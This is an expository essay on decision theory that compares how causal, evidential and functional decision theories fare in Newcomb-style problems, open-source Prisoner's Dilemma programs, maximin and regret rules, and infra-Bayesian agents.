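- **Physical equivalence.** The possible states and actions are the same, the actions have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- **Experiential equivalence.** The agents observe the same things before they decide.
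- **Epistemic equivalence.** The agents give the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

The two agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If an agent knows that it follows XDT, taking the opaque box would give it evidence that XDT permits taking the box, and therefore that the box is empty. The rival gets no such evidence from taking the box. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, Skalse has not found a problem in which XDT loses.

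This response also rules out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent that knows its own theory can foresee that it will take both boxes and infer that the opaque one is empty. An EDT agent that knows its own theory can foresee that it will take only the opaque box and infer that it is full. The two agents then have different beliefs, so the EDT agent's extra money would not be evidence that its theory is better. The comparison would be legitimate only if neither agent could predict its own choice.

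One can also accept that XDT's follower earns less and still hold that it chose correctly. One defence of this view is that XDT could not have earned its followers more, because they would have received nothing if it had recommended the opaque box. A weaker defence compares the follower to a person who declines a lottery ticket that turns out to win. That person made no mistake, but they didn't know the ticket would win, whereas the agent's information settles what is in the opaque box.

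The difficulty with this defence is that the rival doesn't seem to have made a mistake either, since it took $2,000 rather than $1,000. If both agents chose correctly, the rational choice between the same two boxes depends on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse finds this hard to make sense of, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

### What counts as a fair problem

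Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT doesn't win everywhere, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to exactly those agents who follow EDT, or who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also describe a terrible rule that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded people for using it.

They say that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor responds to the choice it forecasts, regardless of how the agent arrives at it. But they call the definition informal, and suggest only that some theory may match or beat every rival in fair problems once someone finds a satisfactory definition of fairness.

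Skalse's problem seems to satisfy the informal definition, because the agent knows how the boxes work and its payoff depends only on which box it takes. Yet an FDT agent does worse than a CDT agent in the version built around FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed a similar case, in which somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. They consider this unfair to the FDT agent, and would compare its result with a CDT agent's result in a game built around a copy of a CDT agent. Applied to Skalse's boxes, this kind of comparison favours FDT, because an FDT agent gets $1,000 in its own version, while an indifferent CDT agent gets at most $1,000 in CDT's version and sometimes nothing. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general, principled way to translate a problem that is unfair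 to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

The causalists Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981) argued that Newcomb's problem itself penalises rational behaviour. Someone the predictor expects to take one box can get $1,000,000 by doing so or $1,001,000 by taking both, while someone she expects to take both can get only nothing or $1,000. On this view, one-boxers get rich because they have better options, even though they choose the worse one.

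| Test of fairness | Newcomb's problem | Skalse's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff depends only on behaviour in this problem | Fair | Fair, as worded |
| Everyone has the same options, whatever they are likely to choose | Unfair | Fair |
| The agents being compared have the same beliefs | Fair only if they cannot foresee their own choices | Unfair if they know their own theories |

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pointed out that supporters of each theory could call a problem fair when its outcome depends on the choice in the way their theory recognises: evidentially for EDT, causally for CDT and logically for FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the same complaint about the claim that FDT earns the most. FDT will come out ahead if only utility that depends on the agent's algorithm counts, but a causalist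 can instead count only utility that the agent causes.

Another commenter tried to avoid the dispute by looking only at outcomes, since almost everyone agrees that it is better to be rich than poor and alive than dead. Someone replied that one must still decide whether to compare the outcomes of a single choice or of adopting a general method of choosing.

### Judging theories by their followers' success

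The philosopher Preston Greene argued for the second kind of comparison in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). He wants a closer connection between rationality and success, and treats the choice of a decision theory as something like an experimental question. In his view, a success-first theory should do well both in Newcomb's problem and in other problems. He doesn't think EDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem are enough to vindicate it, because its success does not carry over to the others.

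An experiment of this kind needs a sample of problems, and the result may depend on the sample. It also needs some assurance that the followers' decisions explain their success. Schwarz gives the example of arguing that people should fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. Those passengers buy first-class tickets because they are rich, and buying one would not make anyone richer.

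Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes a similar point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box end up far richer than green-eyed people who take both, but anyone who takes only one box gives up $1,000 for nothing. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent also takes both boxes in such a case. Wells further suggests that Newcomb's predictor may do much the same thing with a brain scan, rewarding people for a neural property that one-boxers tend to share.

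He then looks for a problem in which everybody has the same opportunities and EDT still does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must accept the box, but can choose to take it free or pay $3,000 for it. Without further information, the agent expects to gain $1,000 by taking the box free and to lose $2,000 by paying for it.

Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss determines the box's contents, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box. If it contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it free, she turns the light on. If it contains the bill and she expects the agent to buy it, she turns the light off. In the other two cases she tosses a coin to decide. The agent may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

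Suppose the predictor is perfect. An EDT agent that has looked at the light calculates as follows:

| What the agent sees | Expected result of buying | Expected result of taking the box free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | About $2,667 |
| Light off | About −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, buying the box is conclusive evidence that it contains the cheque, because the light would be off if the predictor had expected a purchase and the box held the bill. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. When the light is off, taking the box for free is conclusive evidence that it contains the bill, while buying it leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque. The EDT agent therefore buys the box whether the light is on or off.

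Before looking, the agent can foresee that if it looks, it will buy and lose $2,000 on average. If it pays $2,000 not to look, it will take the box free and lose a net $1,000 on average, so it pays. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. An FDT agent does the same, because its decision procedure can affect the light but not the contents of the box.

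A causalist can't make the usual excuse for EDT, because half of all agents get the cheque whatever theory they follow. Wells concludes that the EDT agent is poorer because it chooses badly. A reply in the same journal, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that he has described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. It identifies four problems that his example could describe and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each.

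Wells also discusses a simpler problem, in which people can look into Newcomb's opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because it would take both boxes if it looked. Even so, EDT agents usually finish richer than CDT agents. The richest are people who look for free and then take one box, whatever they see. Wells calls this insane and treats their wealth as proof that average winnings can mislead. But FDT recommends this behaviour, so a success-first theorist could use the same result as evidence for FDT.

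### Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology

Even if average winnings are the right test, we still have to choose which problems to average over. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz uses a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge to answer the claim that one-boxers do better overall. The boxes and options are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has worked out what the agent would do in the original. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes in the original, and nothing if it would take only one.

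Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Someone who would have taken both in the original problem leaves with $1,001,000, and someone who would have taken one leaves with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than Newcomb's problem, since each predictor gives a million dollars to people with a particular disposition. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on how the agent would behave in a different problem.

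Bentham's Bulldog used a similar case against FDT in 2026, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replied with Newcomb's Apology. In Newcomb's Apology, the predictor puts the million in the box if the agent would take one box in the original Newcomb problem, so one-boxers get $1,001,000 and two-boxers get $1,000.

The reply objects that Newcomb's Revenge deceives the simulated agent. The demon's simulation of an FDT agent takes one box because it believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the agent had known in advance that the demon would run this simulation, it would have taken both boxes in the simulation and in reality, and earned $1,001,000. One reader thought this would mean telling the simulation that it was a simulation, which would make it useless for predicting the real agent. The post's author answered that the simulation need only know that it might be one, and have accurate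 probabilities for the possible situations.

If agents can be deceived about the problem they face, even an absurd theory can win. The same author imagines telling an agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all choose A and get nothing. An agent following "Bad Decision Theory", which recommends the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, chooses B and gets $10.

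### The weights that reverse the ranking

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes giving each problem a weight and adding up each theory's weighted winnings. It includes two more problems, in which a predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone who uses a favoured theory.

| Problem | Weight | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | n | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
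| Newcomb's Revenge | r | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | a | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A predictor pays CDT agents | c | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| A predictor pays FDT agents | f | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

FDT's overall lead is therefore:

$999,000 × n + $1,000,000 × (a − r) + $1,000,000 × (f − c)

CDT does better than FDT when (r − a) + (c − f) is greater than 0.999 × n. If the post's symmetry argument is right, a equals r and f equals c, so FDT leads by $999,000 × n, however small n is.

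The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal weights. The next table leaves out the two predictors who reward a favoured theory.

| Newcomb's problem | Revenge | Apology | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | $999,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −$500 |
| One third | One third | One third | $333,000 |
| 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | $9,990 |
| 1% | 50% | 49% | −$10 |

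If Newcomb's problem has only 1 per cent of the weight, moving half a percentage point from Apology to Revenge is enough to put CDT ahead. If it has half the weight, CDT would come out ahead only if Revenge had practically all the rest. So FDT's lead is secure only if the weight on Newcomb's problem is large compared with any difference in weight between its two variants.

Symmetry also doesn't determine which problems to pair. Schwarz pairs Revenge with Newcomb's problem, arguing that neither is more far-fetched and that nobody knows which is more likely. Those two nearly cancel, leaving CDT slightly ahead, as the second row shows. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pairs Revenge with Apology instead, which leaves Newcomb's problem unpaired and puts FDT ahead.

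Giving all three problems equal weight satisfies both pairings, and FDT then leads by $333,000, but only because two of the problems reward one-boxing and one punishes it. Bentham's Bulldog's version of Revenge has a single box, which is full for two-boxers and empty for one-boxers. Adding it as a fourth equally weighted problem puts CDT ahead by $250. Anyone can change the ranking by thinking of another variant, just as anyone could change the value of paying Omega by inventing another predictor.

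A better argument for giving Revenge little weight comes from a commenter on Schwarz's post, who observed that people often decide how much to trust others by judging their character, and reward those who seem unlikely to take advantage. Such situations resemble Newcomb's problem, and demons who punish people for being trustworthy are rare. If this is right, n is much larger than r, and FDT leads even without counting Apology.

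Schwarz replied that everyday situations may look like Newcomb's problem only because we assume that people care only about money, pleasure or time in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputations and each other. Someone who values keeping a promise for its own sake has an ordinary causal reason to keep it, and in that case CDT and FDT recommend the same thing.

The post's own realistic example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and will take them to town only if he believes they will pay him once they arrive. A CDT agent would not pay after reaching town, so a driver who can tell this leaves it behind. In the post, the FDT agent pays and survives. One reader objected, much as MacAskill did, that a human driver goes by things such as facial expressions, so FDT may give no more reason to pay than CDT does. FDT's advantage in everyday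 life therefore depends on how people predict one another and how often they do.

The scores also assume that FDT agents believe every announcement of a Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent whose prior matched the weights would take one box if 0.999 × n + a was greater than r, and two boxes otherwise. It would get the higher of the two theories' totals for Newcomb's problem and its two variants. Skalse's recipe could still produce a problem in which this agent lost, but the problem would have to be built around the agent's prior.

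### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can predict one another by reading source code, so we can use them to test directly how different policies do against different predictors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. In the open-source version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing.

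A program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. If both players submit the same program of this kind, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile. If a comment is added to one of the programs, they no longer match and both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

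Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that look for proofs about the other program's behaviour. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

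The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays itself, since each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, gives the answer. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. Suppose P is provable. FairBot would then find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true.
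2. Peano Arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P.
4. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different languages and can even use different formal systems. FairBot as described searches an unlimited number of proofs, which no real computer could do, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the approach to programs that search only proofs up to a certain length.

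FairBot gets 2 points by cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second check. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. (For the second proof, it may also assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.) CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

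TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. How an opponent would treat TrollBot itself doesn't affect its choice. The table shows how many points each program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
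| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot and DefectBot against all five opponents. But it gets only 1 point against TrollBot, while the naive CooperateBot gets 2. A program that cooperated with DefectBot and defected against TrollBot would get 3 points against TrollBot but none against DefectBot.

That program would also lose PrudentBot's cooperation, because PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot and TrollBot are therefore contrary predictors. Both respond to how a program would treat DefectBot, but each rewards what the other punishes. Neither poses a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because both respond to what the program would do in a different game.

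Compared with PrudentBot, the new program gains 2 points for every TrollBot it meets and loses 1 for every DefectBot or PrudentBot. If it does as well as PrudentBot does against everyone else, it is the better entry when TrollBots make up more than a third of these three kinds of opponent. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists several other programs that cooperate with copies of themselves in equilibrium, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. A player choosing among them would likewise need to know or guess what the other players will submit.

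## Guarantees that need no prior over predictors

An agent that cannot guess which predictors it will face can choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. This requires a list of the predictors it might face, but no probabilities for them.

### Maximin and regret

The maximin rule recommends the policy whose worst result against any predictor on the list is best. A policy's regret against a predictor is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy against that predictor. The minimax regret rule recommends the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

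Suppose the list contains two perfect predictors for Newcomb's problem, the usual faithful one and a contrary one that fills the opaque box only for two-boxers. If the agent must settle on one act, one-boxing guarantees $0 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000. The largest possible regret is $1,001,000 for one-boxing and $999,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is therefore the better choice under both rules, although it yields only $1,000 if the predictor is faithful.

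The agent can do much better by randomising. Let x be its probability of one-boxing, and suppose that each predictor knows x but not how the random draw will turn out. The faithful predictor fills the box with probability x, and the contrary predictor fills it with probability 1 − x. The agent's expected winnings are then:

Against the faithful predictor: x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000

Against the contrary predictor: (1 − x) × $1,001,000

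| Probability of one-boxing | Faithful predictor | Contrary predictor | Guaranteed expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,250 | $250,250 | $250,250 | $750,750 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.25 | $250,750 | $750,750 | $250,750 | $749,250 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

The maximin policy is to one-box half the time, which guarantees an expected $500,500. An agent that knew the predictor was faithful would one-box and get $1,000,000, and one that knew she was contrary would two-box and get $1,001,000. Guarding against both possibilities therefore costs $499,500 if she is faithful and $500,500 if she is contrary. The minimax regret rule gives almost the same policy, one-boxing with probability 0.4995.

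The guarantee also covers less accurate predictors. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, if the agent one-boxes with probability x, a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability x(2α − 1) + (1 − α). An accuracy of 1 gives the faithful predictor, and extending the formula down to 0 gives the contrary one. When x is one half, the forecast probability is one half for every α, so the agent's expected payoff is always $500,500.

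An agent that considers the two predictors equally likely should take both boxes by the q − r rule, for an expected $501,000. That is only $500 more than it gets by randomising, so the protection costs it little. But $501,000 is the average of $1,000 and $1,001,000, so an agent that relies on its prior could do very badly if the prior is wrong. The agent's best policy is worth least under a prior of 50.05 per cent on the faithful predictor, when it is worth exactly $500,500, the same as randomising. A critic could therefore say that maximin uses a prior after all, the most pessimistic one available.

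### What the guarantee assumes

The agent must be able to randomise and must abide by the result. A CDT agent whose draw selects one box notices that the boxes are already full or empty, and takes both. If the predictors foresee this, x is really zero. The $500,500 is also only an average. If the box is filled independently of the agent's draw, the agent leaves with nothing a quarter of the time.

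If the faithful predictor foresaw the draw and filled the box whenever the result was to one-box, the box would still be full with probability x, and the agent's expected winnings would not change. They would also stay the same if the contrary predictor foresaw the draw.

The guarantee depends on both predictors responding in proportion to x. Suppose instead that the faithful predictor fills the box only if one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing, and the contrary predictor only if it is less likely. Whatever x is, at least one of them leaves the box empty, so the best guarantee falls to the $1,000 that the agent gets by always taking both.

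The choice of list matters just as much. If the agent adds the possibility that nobody is predicting and the box is empty, the maximin policy is again to take both boxes for a guaranteed $1,000. The minimax regret policy does not change, because even knowing for certain that the box was empty would be worth less than $1,000 to the agent.

Large prizes have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent adds a second contrary predictor, who offers $1 billion instead of $1 million. The maximin policy is still to one-box half the time, since this predictor is never the worst case. But the minimax regret policy is now to one-box only about once in 1,000 times, because the regret of missing the billion is so large. Neither rule depends on how probable the new predictor is, so anyone who can add to the list of predictors can change the policy, as Pascal's mugger changed Pascal's decision by naming a bigger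 reward.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

An agent that plays many times can learn which predictor it faces, and may then do better than the one-shot guarantee. Computer scientists who study repeated choice usually measure success by regret. They compare the agent's loss with what it would have lost by repeating the best single action throughout, assuming the opponent would have behaved the same way.

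This assumption fails when the opponent reacts to the agent. Suppose a predictor fills Newcomb's box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. Whatever the box already holds, the agent would get $1,000 more that round by taking both. An agent that minimises ordinary regret therefore ends up taking both boxes nearly every time, for $1,000 a round. Always taking one box would have earned it $1,000,000 a round from the second round on.

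Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure, called policy regret, which takes into account how the opponent would have reacted. Let Xₜ be the agent's action in round t, and let fₜ be the loss in that round, between 0 and 1, which may depend on every action so far. Over T rounds, policy regret against the best constant action is:

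E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

The first term is the agent's expected total loss. The second is the total loss it would have had if it had played action y in every round, with the opponent responding to that history.

Ideally, the agent's policy regret would grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average per round shrank towards zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no agent can ensure this against every adaptive opponent. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B in each round. One opponent gives the agent a loss of 0 in every later round if its first move was A, and a loss of 1 if it was B. Another opponent does the reverse. If the agent starts with A with probability x, its expected policy regret over the next 100 rounds is 100 × (1 − x) against the first opponent and 100 × x against the second. At least one of these is 50 or more, and both grow in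 proportion to the number of rounds.

Nothing the agent learns after its first move can help. Yet its ordinary regret is zero against both opponents, because A and B incur the same loss in each later round. The two opponents act like contrary predictors, except that they respond to the first move instead of forecasting it.

### Opponents with limited memory

The agent can keep its policy regret low if the opponent's response depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an existing learning algorithm to do this. The agent repeats each action for a batch of rounds, averages the losses, and gives the algorithm that average as the loss for a single round. The opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch during the first m rounds of a new one, but after that it behaves as if the agent had always played the current action.

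Longer batches make these first rounds matter less, but leave the agent fewer opportunities to learn. With k actions, T rounds and a standard algorithm called EXP3, the best balance keeps policy regret below about:

(m + 1) × (7k log k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. For example, if the agent plays Newcomb's problem a million times against a predictor that looks only at the agent's previous choice, the agent should use batches of about 47 rounds. Its average winnings per round will then be within about $43,000 of those from the better constant policy. If the predictor rewards one-boxing, that means at least about $957,000 a round. If the predictor rewards two-boxing, the agent will learn that too, so it does not have to settle for $500,500. After only 1,000 rounds, however, the bound still allows a shortfall of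 about $430,000 a round.

The agent need not know m, but it must choose the batch length in advance, and the best length depends on how many rounds there will be. The result also compares the agent only with constant policies. If the predictor rewards agents that alternate between taking one box and taking two, an agent can have low policy regret and still miss most of the available money. Arora and colleagues extend the method to comparisons with policies that switch actions a fixed number of times. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) studies a stricter standard, complete policy regret, and finds games in which no agent can meet it efficiently even though the opponent's memory is limited.

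### Targeted optimality

An agent can aim to do very well against the opponents it considers most important and tolerably well against the rest, rather than seek one guarantee against everybody. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, state this aim as formal requirements for repeated games. Under the requirement they call targeted optimality, the designer chooses a class of opponents, and the agent's average payoff against any member must come within a small margin ε of what the best response to that opponent would earn.

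Against all other opponents, the agent must come within ε of its security value, the maximin payoff of a single round. Against copies of itself, it must earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone) that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. The agent must meet all three requirements with high probability after a learning period of reasonable length.

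In Newcomb's problem the security value is $1,000, because a predictor outside the chosen class might always leave the box empty. An agent that targeted predictors with short memories could therefore earn close to $1,000,000 a round from a faithful predictor in that class, and be sure of about $1,000 a round from any predictor.

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm targets stationary opponents, which choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. It first spends some time identifying its type of opponent, then picks a strategy, and switches to the maximin strategy whenever its average payoff drops too low. In a tournament of 200,000-round games, it did better than the other algorithms against nearly every opponent. But in games like Chicken it always gave way to a program designed to bully, because yielding is the best response to an opponent that will dare regardless. So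 this kind of guarantee does not settle whether an agent should give in to threats.

Stationary opponents do not react to the agent, which makes them a poor model of predictors. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 a round against Tit-for-Tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. An agent that considers only stationary opponents always defects, and gets 1 a round after the first.

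The same example shows that low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret, which answers a question raised in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018). Constant cooperation with Tit-for-Tat has no policy regret, because no other constant action does better. Its ordinary regret is 1 a round, because the agent could have got 4 by defecting if Tit-for-Tat had kept cooperating.

Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, extend the target class to opponents that react to the last k rounds. They find that full optimality is impossible even when k is 1. For example, an agent may not know which of two opponents it faces. One always cooperates, so the best response is to defect and get 4 a round. The other plays the grim strategy, cooperating until the agent defects and then defecting forever, so the best response is to cooperate and get 3 a round. The agent can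 only tell them apart by defecting, and if it faces the grim player, it then gets at most 1 a round from then on.

If the agent tests its opponent in this way, it loses 2 a round in the long run against the grim player. If it never does, it loses 1 a round against the cooperator. The best it can do by randomising is to test with probability one third, which limits its expected regret to two thirds of a point per round. (The grim player needs to remember only one round because it looks at its own last move as well as the agent's. Arora and colleagues' result excludes it, since it reacts to a defection however long ago the agent made it.)

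Powers and Shoham offer two remedies. The first leaves such opponents out of the target class. The second lowers the standard, so that the agent has to match only the best average payoff still available after an arbitrary series of opening moves. An agent that provokes the grim player can then still meet the standard, but it doesn't recover the 3 points it lost.

Even with these restrictions, learning can be slow. If each round has four possible outcomes and the opponent reacts to the last ten rounds, it might respond differently to each of more than a million histories. The extended algorithm nevertheless did best in nearly every type of game in Powers and Shoham's tests, though it did less well in purely competitive games such as matching pennies.

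### Planning for the worst within a set

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that cannot describe their whole environment. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, which is unrealistic when the environment contains a predictor at least as complex as the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe a few features of the environment and leave the rest open, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. The agent evaluates each policy by its performance under the worst distribution in the set.

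Kosoy had explained the idea in a 2019 comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), using a repeated version of XOR Blackmail. Suppose that termites infest the house in 10 per cent of rounds and cost $1,000,000 each time. One hypothesis specifies only this frequency, not when the blackmailer's letter will arrive. It guarantees that an agent that never pays will lose at most $100,000 a round on average. Another hypothesis is that there are no termites whenever the agent pays. It fits everything the agent could observe but guarantees very little, because the letter might never come and termites might infest the house every round. The agent learns to follow the first hypothesis and refuses to pay.

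In this respect, infra-Bayesianism is less pessimistic than applying maximin to every conceivable predictor. If the agent can learn that a hypothesis is true, it will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. But the agent still needs a prior that includes a useful hypothesis.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* measured how much reward agents lose through this caution. Agents chose repeatedly between two options, one of which gave 1 point 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better option also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, and planned for the worst case.

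| Worlds that were risky | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Median regret, Bayesian agent | Median regret, infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly mistaken prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The experiment supports worst-case planning for agents that have good reason to distrust their priors, though the 1 per cent prior was an extreme choice.

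### Representing a predictor

Kosoy and Appel adapt worst-case planning to Newcomb's problem, where it seems to work poorly because the worst case is always an empty box. They include one environment for each forecast the predictor might have made, and add an imaginary reward, which they call Nirvana, for any agent that proves the forecast wrong. In one version of the theory, the reward is infinite.

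| | Forecast of one-boxing, box full | Forecast of two-boxing, box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong forecast is now the best possible outcome, so an agent that plans for the worst assumes the forecast is right and takes one box. If the set also includes the contrary predictor, the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes unless it can randomise. It therefore faces the same trade-off as any other maximin agent.

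A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspected that this is just EDT with zero probability assigned to mistaken forecasts. The reply was that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays Omega.

An infra-Bayesian agent pays because of how it updates. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds their value to a running total, whereas a Bayesian agent discards it. After Omega reports tails, the total for the policy of paying therefore still includes 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 from heads. Paying on tails subtracts 0.5 × $100 = $50, so the policy is still worth $4,950, as it was before the toss, while refusing is worth $0.

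The agent still has to learn that Omega behaves as described. In 2019 Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn from observation that a payment depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make binding commitments, since it could then observe how Omega responds to them. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it knew much, and Kosoy replied that the commitments would have to expire.

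### Pseudocausal problems

The Nirvana method works only if the agent has some chance of proving a wrong forecast wrong. Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if it meets this condition. In a pseudocausal problem, what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising cannot affect what happens to it. More exactly, if a probability distribution over outcomes is possible under one policy, it must also be possible under any policy that differs from the first only in situations that never occur under that distribution.

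Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because, even if Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would refuse, the coin may still land tails, and the agent can then prove Omega wrong by paying.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is not pseudocausal if a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box for agents that would take only that box on seeing the money. Such a predictor should give the $1,000,000 to an agent that would take one box if it saw the money and both if it didn't. But the set of environments includes one in which the predictor expects this agent to take both boxes whatever it sees, and so leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as predicted. The prediction about what it would do with a full box was wrong, but the agent never sees a full box and so never reaches Nirvana. Its policy therefore has a worst case of $1,000, the same as always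 taking both boxes, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the first policy.

A small chance of error removes the difficulty. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the agent will sometimes see the million and be able to prove her wrong. Any chance of error is enough if the reward, Nirvana, is infinite, but if it is finite, the chance has to be large enough to affect the agent's choice.

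By the same definition, a world that contains Nomega and no Omega is not pseudocausal. The agent never meets Omega there, so it can never show that Nomega mispredicted its response to Omega. The same is true of a world where lizards reward updateful behaviour on Earth, if the agent has no chance of ever being on Earth. So the condition excludes many of the predictors that make a prior hard to choose but, like Nesov's stipulation, does not show that they are improbable.

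Kosoy and Appel also require the influence of distant future choices to fade. In repeated play, a predictor may decide whether to fill the box based on whether she expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not on whether she expects it to one-box forever, because then a policy change in the remote future would make a large difference now. This resembles Arora and colleagues' limit on memory, but it applies to forecasts instead of past moves.

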